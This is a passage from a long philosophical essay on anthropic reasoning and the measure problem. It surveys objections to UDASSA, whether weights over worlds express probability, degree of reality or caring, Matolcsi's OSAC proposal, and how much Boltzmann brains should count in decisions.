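In *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (2007), Dai argues against the universal distribution itself, because computation is only a small part of mathematics and nobody can be sure that uncomputable worlds don't exist. The standard example of an uncomputable task is the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai imagines aliens selling black boxes that they claim solve the halting problem. The boxes pass every test that human scientists can think of. But the AI that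 protects Earth from fraud runs on UDASSA and forbids the sale, because it assigns zero probability to a box being genuine.

Finney wrote in *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005) that this problem counts against building a theory of the multiverse on the distribution, unless we are absolutely certain that such devices can't exist. When Dai warned of the danger of building UDASSA into an AI, the logician Bruno Marchal replied that even a simple system of arithmetic can prove that uncomputable things exist. But an agent could accept the proof and still give zero weight to everyone living in an uncomputable world.

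Dai tried measuring descriptions in set theory, which covers much more of mathematics. He then had to choose a version of set theory. He could also imagine a device that no version would describe, one that decides the truth of every statement about sets. He eventually concluded that an agent doesn't need a single objective measure, and that the weights can express how much the agent cares about different outcomes.

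### Which universal computer?

Dai's other complaint is that there are infinitely many universal computers, each with its own universal distribution. Each computer can run another's programs through a translator. If the translators between two machines are 20 bits long, no description length differs by more than 20 bits between them, so no weight differs by more than a factor of about a million. King and Ravid's wiki entry *UDASSA* gives a similar limit as the reason for calling the theory "universal". The ratio between the theory's weights and those of any other sampling rule has a bound that depends only on the other rule's complexity.

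A fixed factor is tolerable in prediction because someone who starts with a strange universal computer may predict poorly at first, but her observations will gradually correct her. Nothing corrects an instance weight in this way. Suppose Alice and Bob both have 30-bit addresses on one machine, while another machine has a built-in shortcut that reaches Alice in 10 bits but still needs 30 for Bob. An agent who uses the second machine will count Alice's interests about a million times as much as Bob's. For any person, some universal computer has a very short program that picks that person out. Restricting the choice to simple computers would require another computer to judge their simplicity.

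Christiano calls the choice of a notion of complexity unacceptably arbitrary. He hoped to find a good argument for one notion over another, but he knew of none and could not see why there should be one.

### People who are easy to find

Carlsmith objects that UDASSA gives identical people different weights for no good reason. He imagines a million identical people in numbered white rooms, each picked out by a pointer that contains the room number in binary. His universal computer reads three symbols (0, 1 and an end mark), so each extra digit divides the weight by 3. The number 10 is 1010 in binary, three digits longer than 1, so the person in room 10 has 1/27 of the weight of the person in room 1.

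Suppose you wake once in room 1 and once in room 2, without being able to tell which is which. The number 2 is 10 in binary, so the rooms have weights of 3/4 and 1/4. Someone offers you a deal that pays $30 in room 1 and costs $70 in room 2. By these weights it is worth

¾ × 30 − ¼ × 70 = $5,

and you accept it both times, losing $40 overall. Carlsmith cannot believe that a room number makes you likelier to be in room 1. If the weights instead represent concern, he thinks they are a form of prejudice. An agent who followed them might give a lollipop to the person in room 1 instead of saving the arm of the person in room 100.

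Carlsmith admits that the shortest real pointers probably have nothing to do with room numbers. But whatever they are based on, some people will probably still get more weight than others. Equal weights for infinitely many people add up to either infinity or zero, so in an infinite world any rule with a finite positive total has to weight people unequally, even if they are all identical. Unequal weights alone therefore can't be enough reason to reject UDASSA. Basing the inequality on the length of a program is harder to defend.

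It is also very hard to work out who the favoured people are. Carlsmith imagines God creating ten people if a coin lands heads and ninety if it lands tails. Their rooms have prime numbers on the doors and contain hats of various sizes, some with singing pigeons on them. The probability of heads is 1/10 under SIA and 1/2 under SSA. Under UDASSA it depends on whether the shortest pointer uses primes, hats, pigeons or something nobody has thought of. No program can compute the universal distribution exactly. Finney considers approximations good enough, but there is none for a case like this.

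Given her ignorance, an agent could weight the ten people in the heads world equally. That would avoid the favouritism in small cases, but it would not tell her how to weigh ten people against ninety, or what to do when there are infinitely many. Carlsmith thinks anyone who uses UDASSA to answer such questions is guessing.

### Random events and simple distributions

Matolcsi, who devised the chocolate bets, admires how UDASSA handles infinite worlds but sees a problem with randomness. Suppose someone has watched 1,000 quantum events, each with two equally likely results. Picking out her branch of a many-worlds universe takes about 1,000 bits, unless her results follow a simple rule. If a 100-bit program can generate one sequence of results that only looks random, should she conclude that she is seeing that sequence and that quantum events are pseudo-random?

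She should if the weights fall so steeply with length that all the long descriptions together have little weight. Suppose every n-bit description had a weight of 2^−2n. All 2^1000 possible records would then have a total weight of 2^1000 × 2^−2000, or 2^−1000, while the pseudo-random record alone would have 2^−200. The version of UDASSA that Matolcsi considers first has weights that fall this steeply. It also implies that any constant in the laws of physics almost certainly comes from a simple formula, which he sees no reason to believe.

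Matolcsi's repair replaces simple programs with simple probability distributions. Each program describes a distribution over moments of experience. A moment's weight is the sum, over all such programs, of 2^−(program length) times the probability that the program's distribution gives the moment. If a 40-bit program can describe choosing a branch by the Born rule, it gives each record only 2^−1040, but it gives all the records together 2^−40. That is far more than the 2^−100 from the pseudo-random generator, so someone who sees an apparently random record has no reason to suspect a hidden rule. A constant of physics can likewise come from a uniform distribution over some range, although simple values such as 1 keep some extra weight.

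Finney's definition already comes close to this, because the coin tosses that supply the program can also supply the random choices. A program that reads 1,000 extra bits to select a branch is 1,000 bits longer for each record, but there are 2^1000 records to add up. Christiano made a similar point when readers asked whether UDASSA implies that we should see too many simple sequences, such as ten heads in a row. He expects at most a slight excess. If a special instruction for ten heads takes 20 bits, it raises the weight of that sequence from 2^−10 to 2^−10 + 2^−20, an increase of about 0.1%. Matolcsi thinks the people who made UDASSA popular may have meant this version all along.

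Using distributions also eases a worry Finney had about many worlds. He expected the address of a branch to be longer than a complete record of the brain it pointed to, because there are so many branches. But the same moment of experience occurs on every branch that differs only in things the observer hasn't noticed. A distribution adds those branches together without specifying any one of them.

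### The obelisk race

Even with this repair, agents can increase the weight of their own experiences by making themselves easier to find. Matolcsi imagines civilisations that compete to build the largest golden obelisk. Suppose a world has 2^20 (about a million) similar civilisations, so picking one out by number takes 20 bits. If "the civilisation with the largest golden obelisk" takes only 12 bits, the winner's pointer is 8 bits shorter and its people's experiences get about 256 times as much weight. If the value of its people's lives is proportional to the wealth it has left, a civilisation that spent half its wealth to win would be about 128 times better off.

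All the other civilisations have the same incentive, but only one obelisk can be the largest. If all of them spend half their wealth and each has an equal chance of winning, the expected weight of each rises by 1 part in 4,096 while its wealth falls by half. Matolcsi grants that the first obelisks might be worth building, because they would shift weight from bare rock to inhabited planets. He expects that civilisations would soon be competing over a fixed total. The extra weight would probably go to a civilisation that did something easy to describe but which takes a lot of resources, such as calculating very late digits of π. Civilisations that reason alike might each decide not to compete, expecting the others to do the same, but he thinks enough would compete anyway to waste a large share of their resources.

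Matolcsi sees this as a reason to distrust any theory that recommends joining the race. If the weights measure how real things are, the theory also implies that building an obelisk could make a nearby party more real, which he finds strange.

### Summoning a world by writing it down

A stranger example of Matolcsi's, partly inspired by Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, involves people in a universe with simple laws but limited usable energy. They cannot live forever there, so their mathematicians write a program that specifies a world with unlimited time and resources. The people then add detailed records of their own brains to the program. These records make it extremely long, perhaps 10¹⁸ bits, so the new world has negligible weight. No computer in the old universe could run the program forever.

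They therefore print the program and cover whole galaxies with copies of the text. A much shorter program can now produce the new world by generating the old universe, finding the most common text in it and running that text. If the last two steps take 200 bits, the new world has a weight of at least 2^−(K+200), where K is the length of the old universe's program. The new world has this weight even though nobody has built a computer to run it, because the weight depends only on how briefly a program can describe that world.

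Matolcsi thinks this is silly. The trick works because UDASSA gives weight to the output of every possible program, including programs that nothing in the physical world runs. An agent who gave weight only to worlds that physically exist would have no reason to print the text, but she would still have a reason to build obelisks. She would also need another way to decide which worlds physically exist. If the weights are hers to choose, she could also refuse to count a description that someone had shortened on purpose.

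### Charging for computing time

A reader of Matolcsi's post suggested a different fix, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior*, which weights programs by their running time as well as their length. Roughly, a program of L bits that runs for T steps gets a weight of 2^(−L)/T, so doubling the running time halves the weight, just as adding one bit does.

Matolcsi doubts that this would stop the obelisk race. If computing a universe takes time in proportion to its age, people who lived when ours was half as old have only a 1-bit advantage over us, which a large enough obelisk would outweigh. The reader replied that a program might have to run the universe far into the future to identify the largest obelisk. In the example with a million civilisations, the obelisk saves 8 bits, so the saving would disappear if the search took 256 times as much computing as finding the winner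 by number. The speed prior could therefore end a race to build the largest obelisk of all time, but builders could compete instead for a landmark that was quicker to find, such as the largest obelisk in the first 20 billion years.

World-summoning would still work under the speed prior. The new world's program already contains the people, so their lives can begin almost as soon as it starts running. By then the machine has computed the old universe up to the time of the printing, so running the new world for as many steps again only doubles the total running time, which adds a penalty of 1 bit. The speed prior would eventually reduce the value of immortality, because outputs that take more than t steps even by the fastest method have a total weight of about 1/t.

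A larger penalty for running time might discourage both schemes, but it would also penalize our own past too heavily. A program that started the world yesterday, with fossils and false memories already in place, could then outweigh one that computed 13.8 billion years of history.

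## Is the measure a fact about the world or a choice about what to care about?

A *measure* is a set of weights over worlds, or over moments of experience, that adds up to a finite total. UDASSA supplies one, but someone can use its weights without deciding whether they represent how likely each world is, how real it is, or how much the agent cares about it. In Armstrong's derivation of Beauty's prices, the weight of a world, P(w), is an ordinary probability, and only the weight of an instance, m(i), reflects what the agent cares about. Wei Dai suggested that P(w) might also reflect what the agent cares about.

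### What the weight of a world could mean

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai treats probabilities as weights on possible histories of the world. He lists four interpretations of the weights and gives his doubts about each.

| Which possible worlds are real | What a weight expresses | Dai's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | Belief about which world is real | It seems arbitrary which world is real, and very lucky that it contains life, since most possible worlds don't |
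| All of them | Belief about which world I am in | Before I observe anything, I have no reason to favour one world, yet the weights can't all be equal |
| All of them, to different degrees | How real the world is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and we know nothing about what makes them so |
| All of them | How much I care about the world | It seems arbitrary which worlds I care about, though perhaps people may have arbitrary values |

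(Supporters of degrees of reality often call what the worlds have more or less of "reality fluid".)

Dai thinks arbitrariness is the main problem for all four. A prior should describe the beliefs of someone who has observed nothing, so it should contain no information, but any particular set of weights contains some. For example, one could work out from the weights of the universal distribution which universal computer produced them. Evolution may have built useful expectations into our genes, but if it did so by a process like learning, that process also needed a prior.

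He leans towards the caring reading because arbitrariness is least troubling there. That reading also suits an updateless agent, who never treats her weights as beliefs to revise. But it adds another hard problem about values, which may remain unsolved.

How an agent interprets the measure need not affect what she does. Suppose the shortest program for one world has 10 bits and the shortest for another has 13, so the first world gets eight times the weight. An agent who can create 1 unit of value in the first world or 5 in the second will choose the first, whether she thinks it is eight times as likely, eight times as real or eight times as important to her. But if someone else prefers the second world, she can call him mistaken under the first two interpretations, while under the third he only has different preferences.

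### Wishful thinking

One of Dai's readers asked why, if people are free to choose the weights, he shouldn't care only about worlds where everything happens to turn out as he wants. He argued that there are infinitely many such worlds and that he would never have to make an effort again. Dai answered that the reader presumably also cared about other worlds and wanted to make them better. He compared choosing weights for comfort to rewriting your utility function so that every outcome has infinite utility.

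Dai also proposed a test. Suppose someone gives you a conclusive argument that all possible worlds are real. Would you put all your money into lottery tickets? If you would carry on much as before, you already care more about worlds with simple, regular laws.

The reader thought this was a good point but still wanted to appeal to experience. When he was younger he had tried wishing for things, and it hadn't worked. If the measure is a choice about what to care about, his memories can't show that worlds where wishes come true are unreal. But he can only affect worlds where his wishes have failed so far, because a person with his memories exists only in those. In some of them, wishes will start coming true tomorrow, and his only reason not to plan for that is that he doesn't care about those worlds.

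Dai's reply therefore depends on what people actually care about. It is no argument against an agent who really cared only about lucky worlds.

### Caring about simple worlds

In 2014 the AI researcher Scott Garrabrant developed the caring reading into a fuller view. He believes that every mathematically possible world exists, and that none exists more than any other. In his example, a starting pattern in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules, eventually produces a civilisation, and an inhabitant invents a device that could destroy it. Programmers who have simulated this world up to the crisis then cancel the project. The character who speaks for Garrabrant still hopes the inhabitants survive, because the rules determine what happens to them whether or not anyone runs the program. When he hears that the rules actually take millions of bits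 to describe, he still hopes they survive, but much less strongly.

Someone with these preferences behaves almost exactly like someone who thinks simple worlds are more likely. Benya (2014), in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, describes a possible world just like ours until purple pumpkins start falling from the sky. Garrabrant would not prepare for the pumpkins, because a program for that world would need many extra bits, so he cares correspondingly little about it. He asks how this differs from not expecting them.

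But if no measure favours orderly worlds, why do we find ourselves in one? Garrabrant thinks the question makes no sense, because an orderly world can be unlikely only relative to a measure. Benya says that all possible experiences occur, including orderly ones, so ours should not surprise us. A commenter replied that most worlds are complicated and look complicated, so a theory that leads us to expect a simple world has a great advantage. Garrabrant can consistently refuse to explain the order we see, but people who believe in a measure will see this as a weakness in his view.

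Benya also points out that a world can look simple when it isn't. If someone had intervened in Earth's history to stop orchids from evolving, physicists would still discover the same laws and conclude that those laws had produced everything around them. Worlds with hidden interference like this vastly outnumber simple ones. On Garrabrant's view, you should still act as if your world were simple, because the people in the simple world matter most to you, and they will act well if everyone who reasons like you does the same.

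Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Benya's post, suspected that Garrabrant would have called it "physics racism" to value people less because their laws of physics are complicated, before he met this problem. Garrabrant replied that he is trying to value all worlds equally. Suppose we give equal weight to every infinite string of random bits that a universal computer could read. A 10-bit program begins eight times as large a share of these strings as a 13-bit program, so the simpler world gets eight times the weight. This makes the preference for simplicity look fairer, but the weights still depend on which computer reads the strings.

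### How far does the preference for simplicity go?

Benya agrees with much of this but doubts that his concern for a world falls with its complexity as fast as description length requires. He imagines that a bell rings and a voice tells everyone on Earth that they live in a multiverse without a measure. If describing this event takes 100 bits, worlds that contain it have about 10⁻³⁰ of the weight of worlds that don't. An agent with those weights would hardly bother to plan for the voice, but Benya wants a plan. He cares somewhat less about a world with one inexplicable event, but nowhere near that much less. His plan is to act as if existence might be more than a matter of preference until he hears the voice or sees something equally disorderly, and then to act on Garrabrant's view.

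In the same discussion, Dai suggested why simplicity weights seem sensible even if they aren't quite right. A brain contains a finite amount of information, so it can't spread its concern over worlds in a way that differs too much from some version of the universal distribution. An agent that used the distribution would look reasonable to us while pursuing the wrong values. Dai thought progress would first require a better understanding of what it means for a person to have one set of values rather than another.

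Kokotajlo mainly objected that anyone could rescue any theory by choosing suitable values. Suppose you believe that a teapot orbits the Sun between Mars and Jupiter. In a large enough universe, infinitely many copies of you live in solar systems with such a teapot. You could declare that those copies matter most to you and then act as if the teapot were there. Garrabrant conceded that there was no objective difference between this and his own view, just as he could give no objective reason why killing is wrong. He still holds, from his own perspective, that killing is wrong and that simple worlds matter more.

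That concession means that agreement with ordinary behaviour no longer counts in favour of the theory. Kokotajlo imagines people who disagree about which notion of simplicity to use and therefore expect different results from a new particle collider. After the experiment, those who had expected the wrong result could say that they turned out to live in a more complicated world and that they had never made a prediction. The result would still affect what they did next, since they could now influence only worlds in which it had occurred. But it would give them no reason to think their original weights had been mistaken.

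Kokotajlo also bet that if someone proved that an objective measure favouring simple worlds exists, Garrabrant would gladly go back to valuing all worlds equally. Garrabrant agreed that he would replace his own measure with the objective one, rather than multiply the two and count simplicity twice. This makes his weights look more like a substitute for a fact he believes is missing than an ordinary preference, such as a liking for music.

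### Quantum branches and the caring measure

Quantum mechanics already supplies numbers that could serve as weights, namely the squared amplitudes that the Born rule treats as probabilities. If many worlds is true, it is hard to see what these could be probabilities of, since every result is certain to occur on some branch. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, proposes that they measure how much a rational person should care about each of her future selves. She calls these weights a *caring measure*.

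In Greaves's example, Alice is about to measure a particle that can be spin-up or spin-down. Greaves thinks Alice has nothing to be unsure about, because she knows that one successor will see "up", another will see "down", and both will continue her life. Some other philosophers think Alice should be unsure which result she will see.

She may still have to weigh one successor's interests against the other's. Suppose that if Alice signs a form, her spin-down successor will get chocolate, while someone will force her spin-up successor to eat olives, which she hates. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. Let the chocolate be worth 1 and the olives −1. If the spin-down branch has a weight of 2/3, signing is worth

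⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−1) = ⅓,

and Alice should sign. If the branches have equal weights, she should be indifferent.

Greaves thinks that caring weights can also replace probabilities in testing a theory. The many-worlds interpretation predicts that every possible series of results occurs on some branch, so without weights no experiment could support it. If Alice bets according to her caring measure but revises her confidence in the theory by a rule other than the usual one, a bookmaker can offer her bets that lose money on every branch. This suggests that she should treat results with a high caring weight as she would probable ones. Greaves does not regard the argument as conclusive, partly because it doesn't apply to someone who insists that the results are irrelevant and never changes her confidence.

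### Does rationality fix the branch weights?

David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace claim to prove that a rational agent must use the Born weights. When the amplitudes are equal, Deutsch's symmetry argument gives equal weights. For unequal amplitudes, the proof needs an assumption that Wallace calls *measurement neutrality*. It requires an agent to be indifferent between two ways of measuring the same quantity on the same quantum state if each result brings the same reward either way.

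Suppose result A has a squared amplitude of 2/3 and result B has 1/3. An apparatus can measure them indirectly by linking the particle to a second system with three equally weighted results, two of which go with A and one with B. By symmetry, each of the three gets a weight of 1/3, so A gets 2/3. Measurement neutrality implies that the same weights apply to a direct measurement, which we can picture as producing just one branch for A and one for B.

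Someone who cares equally about every branch will reject this last step. She gives A a weight of 2/3 when it occurs on two of three branches, and 1/2 when it occurs on one of two. Greaves thinks it would beg the question to call her irrational just because she cares how many successors she has.

Greaves has a different objection to counting branches. Their number isn't well defined, because branches separate gradually and physics doesn't determine exactly where one ends and the next begins. A slightly different way of dividing up the quantum state can greatly change how many branches contain result A while leaving their total weight almost the same. An agent who tries to count every branch equally therefore has no definite rule to follow.

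Greaves knows of no plausible rival to the Born rule, but she doesn't think Deutsch and Wallace's proof compels anyone to accept the rule. She would instead treat it as a basic principle that rational people care about their successors in proportion to squared amplitude. She compares this with caring about your own future. If being the same person tomorrow consists only in certain physical and psychological connections, there may be no further reason to care about whoever has those connections to you, but few people stop caring about their future as a result.

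In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Price (2008) argues that rationality doesn't require us to care about branches in proportion to their weight. Decision theory helps people pursue whatever preferences they have. If many worlds is true, all the branches are real, so someone can have preferences about the whole collection. In ordinary life, we neglect an improbable outcome because it probably won't happen. But a person in pain on a low-weight branch definitely exists, and Price sees no reason why a small weight should make that pain matter less.

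He imagines that a shark has bitten off his right leg at Bondi Beach. Surgeons offer to make a reversed copy of his left leg and attach it, and he accepts the small risk that the operation will go wrong. He then learns that they will actually copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up legless in another ward. He is much less happy with this plan, and hearing that the other ward is on a branch with very low weight doesn't help.

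Price thinks such choices resemble the division of goods within a group. A parent might leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Many people would choose the equal division, although no child gets more from it. Positive weights on the children's inheritances can't produce this preference, because the extra $600 adds value whatever the weights are. The formula used here for the value of a policy adds up weighted benefits, so it can represent the preference only if v(i) includes something like the seventh child's resentment. Price's objection therefore applies to weighted sums in general as well as to the Born weights.

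Greaves replies that Alice's successors are all Alice, while the seven children are different people. Price answers that a decision depends on what the agent cares about when she makes it, whether or not that includes her own future. He offers no complete alternative, though, and admits there may be no single rational way to decide in a branching world.

### How free are instance weights?

Branch weights are the best candidates for a measure that everyone must accept, because physics defines them and experimental results match the Born rule. If rationality alone doesn't require an agent to use them, it can hardly require her to give a particular weight to Dai's hundredth machine, for which physics has no comparable number.

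Counting branches fails for a reason that has little to do with anyone's values. There is no number of branches to multiply concern by. A rule for redundant hardware could fail in the same way. If there is no fact about how many minds a half-insulated computer runs, an agent who decides to count minds equally still hasn't given that computer a weight. She has to base the weight on something definite, such as the amount of matter or the strength of the insulation.

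The Born weights are also compatible with different views about copies within a branch. An agent could weight Alice's successors by squared amplitude and still decide that a lockstep copy on the same branch adds nothing. Ignoring copies conflicts with Deutsch's derivation of the Born rule, but someone who takes the rule as a basic principle, as Greaves does, doesn't need the derivation.

### Several distributions, each with a ceiling

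Matolcsi agrees that the weights are a choice but doesn't see why simple worlds should get most of the weight. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), he imagines a voice from a burning bush telling you that this is the most just and merciful of worlds, full of spirits and miracles. He thinks it would be strange to walk away because you had already decided to care only about mathematically simple worlds. He thinks simplicity weights appeal to people because they have seen physics succeed, so the weights already reflect what they have learned.

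Matolcsi calls his proposal *Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care*, or OSAC. An agent cares about several distributions over worlds and moments, each with its own weight. She scores an action within each distribution, multiplies each score by the distribution's weight, and adds up the results. Scores are capped, so no distribution can contribute more than its weight.

One of his examples covers every point of space and time in the universe, with a discount of 1% per billion years from the Big Bang. He supposes that this distribution has a weight of 2%. If joy filled the whole universe at all times, it would earn the full 2%. Now suppose that an action raises the fraction of space filled with joy from 0.002 to 0.003, starting 13 billion years after the Big Bang and lasting for a billion years. If we apply the discount in steps of a billion years, that period has a share of 0.01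 × 0.99¹³, or about 0.0088, of the whole distribution. The action adds

0.02 × 0.001 × 0.0088 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁷

to the agent's total. If the improvement were permanent, it would add about a hundred times as much.

Suppose astronomers then discover that space contains a hundred times as many stars as they thought. The weight stays at 2%, because the score measures the fraction of space that is full of joy, not the total amount of joy. If the agent's civilisation can reach the same fraction of the larger universe, its possible contribution is unchanged. If it can reach only the same number of stars as before, its possible contribution falls to a hundredth of what it was. For a total utilitarian, the discovery would make a full universe worth a hundred times as much.

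The ceiling also blocks arguments like Pascal's wager. A distribution with a weight of 1 in 20,000 can never count for more than that, so infinite rewards in it can't dominate every decision.

Matolcsi admits that OSAC resembles average utilitarianism, but it often averages over regions of space and time instead of over people. A few million blissful people in a garden on Earth would have high average well-being, but they would fill a negligible part of most of his distributions, so he wants humanity to spread to the stars.

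### Where the weights lead

Matolcsi gives only about 0.1% of his concern to mathematically simple worlds as such. The rest covers things like the most dramatic worlds, the best moments and the worst ones. He still expects to spend nearly all his effort on the ordinary world, because a person who sees regular physical laws has little chance of influencing a dramatic world. There would have to be some odd connection, such as a deity who raises its heirs in places like this one. He gives such stories a weight of 0.1%, then divides by four because they are so contrived. The other distributions then account for about

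0.999 × 0.001 × ¼ ≈ 0.025%,

compared with 0.1% for simple worlds, so they have a fifth of his total influence. He lowers this to about 1%, mainly because he has no idea how to help a world that works in such an unknown way. He says that the numbers are made up, though he thinks the conclusion is roughly right.

Matolcsi also applies OSAC to a version of the presumptuous philosopher. Two theories seem equally plausible, and each implies a million equally real worlds, one for each value of a physical constant from 1 to 1,000,000. Theory A allows life in all of them. Theory B allows it in only one, but doesn't predict which. Scientists measure the constant and get 343,551. Under SIA, theory B now has a probability of about one in a million, which he finds too low.

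Suppose Matolcsi cares about three distributions: habitable worlds under either theory, under A, and under B, with weights in the ratio 10 : 1 : 1. Nearly all the worlds in the combined distribution belong to A. If B is true, he can make a significant difference only to the third distribution, so he bets on B at odds that correspond to a probability of 1/12, or about 8.3%. If B had predicted the value 343,551 in advance, SIA would give B only 50%. Matolcsi would bet on B with near certainty, because someone who sees that value can affect only about a millionth of the other two distributions.

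These answers seem more reasonable than SIA's, but they depend on the ratio he chose. With a ratio of 3 : 1 : 1, the first answer would be 20%. He requires that when a distribution splits into two narrower ones, their weights add up to less than the original's, which keeps the first answer below 25%. He also has to judge which differences deserve separate distributions. He would allow them for rival laws of physics but not for the two sides of a coin.

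Matolcsi regards all this as a provisional guess at what he would value after much longer reflection, so he feels free to add a "no shenanigans" clause that denies extra weight to the winners of the obelisk race. He thinks this is no worse than having to rely on judgement elsewhere in ethics.

### Doing without a measure

*PSA* (2026), a short post about the measure problem, criticizes the caring reading as unmotivated because, intuitively, whether something exists, or how likely it is, shouldn't depend entirely on what anyone wants. But it also objects to the odd consequences of simplicity weights, and so proposes using no measure at all.

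The idea comes from work by the philosopher Toby Ord on the hyperreal numbers that MacAskill also uses. Some of these numbers are infinite, and adding one to an infinite number makes it larger. Planting an apple tree therefore increases the total even if there are infinitely many already. The post suggests that an agent could simply add up everything she cares about across all possible worlds. To predict her next observation, she would count all the computations that lead to experiences like hers and work out what proportion continue in each way.

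The post acknowledges that the total can depend on the order in which she adds the worlds' values. Suppose there are infinitely many good worlds, each worth 1, and infinitely many bad ones, each worth −1. If she alternates between them, the running total switches between 1 and 0. If she takes two good worlds for every bad one, she still gets to every world eventually, but the total after n worlds is about n/3 and grows without limit. With two bad worlds for every good one, it falls without limit. The order also affects her predictions, because the proportion of good worlds approaches 1/2, 2/3 or 1/3.

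A commenter objected that counting can't replace probabilities even for a biased coin, which has two outcomes with unequal chances. The author replied that within a single universe, including a quantum multiverse, the agent would still integrate over whatever weights physics provides. The proposal therefore removes the measure over universes but keeps the one over branches.

Ord's rigorous results cover much simpler settings than a sum over all possible worlds. The post's author suggests that the only principled order for adding up the worlds might be the order in which some universal computer lists them, and that simple worlds might appear more often in the sum. This could bring back a preference for simplicity, along with some of its problems. Someone would also have to choose the computer, and that choice would again affect how much each world counts.

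## How much should Boltzmann brains count?

In some cosmologies, Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary people by a factor with too many digits to write out. Even if an agent gives each Boltzmann brain only a tiny fixed fraction of a person's weight, the brains' combined interests could outweigh those of all ordinary people.

### Why there could be so many

Random motion in a gas at equilibrium occasionally makes part of the gas more orderly. The chance of a drop in entropy of size S is about e^−S, so small drops are far more common than large ones. In 1896 the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann published a suggestion by his assistant, Schütz, that our whole region of the universe is a rare fluctuation of this kind. Arthur Eddington objected in 1931 that a fluctuation that produces one observer is much more likely than one that also produces a galaxy around her, so if Schütz were right, nearly all observers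 would see disorder everywhere else.

Cosmologists now trace the order we see to the Big Bang, but the distant future may still produce observers by chance. In the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, empty space has a constant energy that makes the universe expand forever. Space eventually becomes almost empty but keeps a temperature slightly above absolute zero. Carroll treats this space as an extremely cold gas and estimates that forming a brain from it would lower the entropy by about 10⁶⁶, so the chance of one forming in any given region and period is about e^(−10⁶⁶).

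He compares two imaginary universes, each the size of our observable universe. Each contains between 10¹¹ and 10¹²⁴ ordinary observers. One lasts about as long as our universe has so far, and almost certainly contains no Boltzmann brains. The other lasts for about e^(10¹²²) seconds. Multiplying that number by e^(−10⁶⁶) barely changes the exponent, so this universe contains about e^(10¹²²) Boltzmann brains. Changing the definition of a brain would not affect the comparison.

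Some cosmologists test their models by comparing how many ordinary observers and Boltzmann brains the models predict. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026), for example, requires that ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann brains, and derives from this a condition on the length of each cosmic cycle.

### Do vacuum fluctuations qualify?

A brain that forms from the thermal radiation of an expanding universe is a real object, although it would soon freeze. Quantum theory may also allow brains in a perfect vacuum. The quantum state of a small region of empty space is a combination of everything the region could contain, including a brain thinking your present thoughts.

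Davenport and Olum (2010), in *Are there Boltzmann brains in the vacuum?*, estimate that a 1 kg brain has a chance of about e^(−10⁶⁹) of forming as a thermal fluctuation, and about e^(−10⁵⁰) of forming as a vacuum fluctuation that lasts a tenth of a second, long enough for one thought. If vacuum brains count at all, they outnumber thermal ones by a factor of about e^(10⁶⁹).

One reason to exclude vacuum brains is that they can never send out a lasting signal, so their thoughts affect nothing else. But the same would be true of a person in a perfectly sealed box, and it would be strange to stop counting her. Another reason is that vacuum brains never undergo *decoherence*, the irreversible interaction with the surroundings that gives quantum events definite outcomes, and some physicists hold that nothing has really happened without it. But a measuring device could detect a vacuum brain halfway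 through its existence and make it permanent, and on this view its earlier thoughts would become real only after it had thought them.

Davenport and Olum also imagine a computer on one of the two paths an electron can take through an experiment. The computer simulates a person thinking, then runs backwards and erases every trace, so there is no fact about which path the electron took. Suppose there are 1,000 of these computers and 10 ordinary ones, and you know you are running on one of them. If every computation counts, the odds are 100 to 1 that yours is one that gets erased. If erased computations never count, you are certainly on an ordinary computer. If a minute on each machine is worth 1, an agent adding up value gets a total of 1,010 when erased computations count and 10 when they don't. Davenport and Olum find neither answer entirely satisfactory.

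There may also be few thermal brains. According to an argument quoted in *No Boltzmann Brains in an Empty Expanding Universe*, any patch of such a universe settles into the vacuum, and only a few brains can form before it does. The vacuum is an unchanging state, so on this view nothing in it fluctuates unless something measures it.

### When their welfare cancels out

Boltzmann brains can affect a decision in two ways. Someone who uses self-locating probabilities may worry that she is one. Someone who adds up value may also care what happens to them, even if she is certain she is an ordinary person.

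This concern usually makes no difference to what she should do. Suppose all Boltzmann brains together have a weighted value of B, and two policies are worth 5 and 3 to everyone else. The totals are B + 5 and B + 3, so the first policy is better by 2 whatever B is. The brains' weight matters only if her choice affects how many of them form or is correlated with what some of them do.

This cancellation works only if B is finite. If infinitely many brains each have the same positive weight, B may be infinite, in which case adding 5 or 3 does not change it. The agent then has to compare policies without comparing totals, or use weights with a finite sum.

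Even a finite number of Boltzmann brains can affect an average utilitarian's decisions. Suppose the brains' average welfare is −1 and they vastly outnumber everyone else. Creating a person with a welfare of −0.5 would then raise the average, even though that person's life is bad. An average utilitarian who counted Boltzmann brains might therefore want to create huge numbers of people with slightly bad lives.

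Nobody today can affect how many Boltzmann brains form. A civilisation that could change the long-term future of empty space might be able to. If it counted every brain fully, the brains' welfare would outweigh everything else it cared about.

### Should you be happy for their sake?

Correlated choices are more complicated. Stuart Armstrong asks whether someone with many Boltzmann duplicates has a duty to be happy so that the duplicates will be happy too. He thinks this reasoning is mistaken for brains that exist only for an instant, because some of them are happy and some are sad whatever you do, and cheering up only changes which of them match you.

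He compares this to a puzzle in which a reliable predictor sends you a letter saying that you have termites if and only if you won't pay £1,000. Paying only affects whether you are in a world where you get the letter, and doesn't get rid of any termites.

A Boltzmann brain has to last long enough to make a decision and experience the result. The decision also has to cause the result. Deciding to be happy achieves nothing if random events flood the brain with pain a moment later. For brains that meet these conditions but last no more than about ten seconds, Armstrong separates an agent's preferences into a goal term and a happiness term. Let g(a) be how much action a advances her goals in the outside world, and h(a) the happiness it gives her. A causal decision theorist who thinks she has a probability p of being a Boltzmann brain values the action at

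(1 − p) × (g(a) + h(a)) + p × k(a),

where k(a) is the happiness of a Boltzmann brain that does a. The goal term is missing from the second part because such a brain disappears before it can achieve anything. Only exact copies matter to this agent, since those are the only brains she could be.

An agent who counts correlated choices, and cares about everyone's happiness, values the action at

g(a) + h(a) + Σ P(b) × k(b, a).

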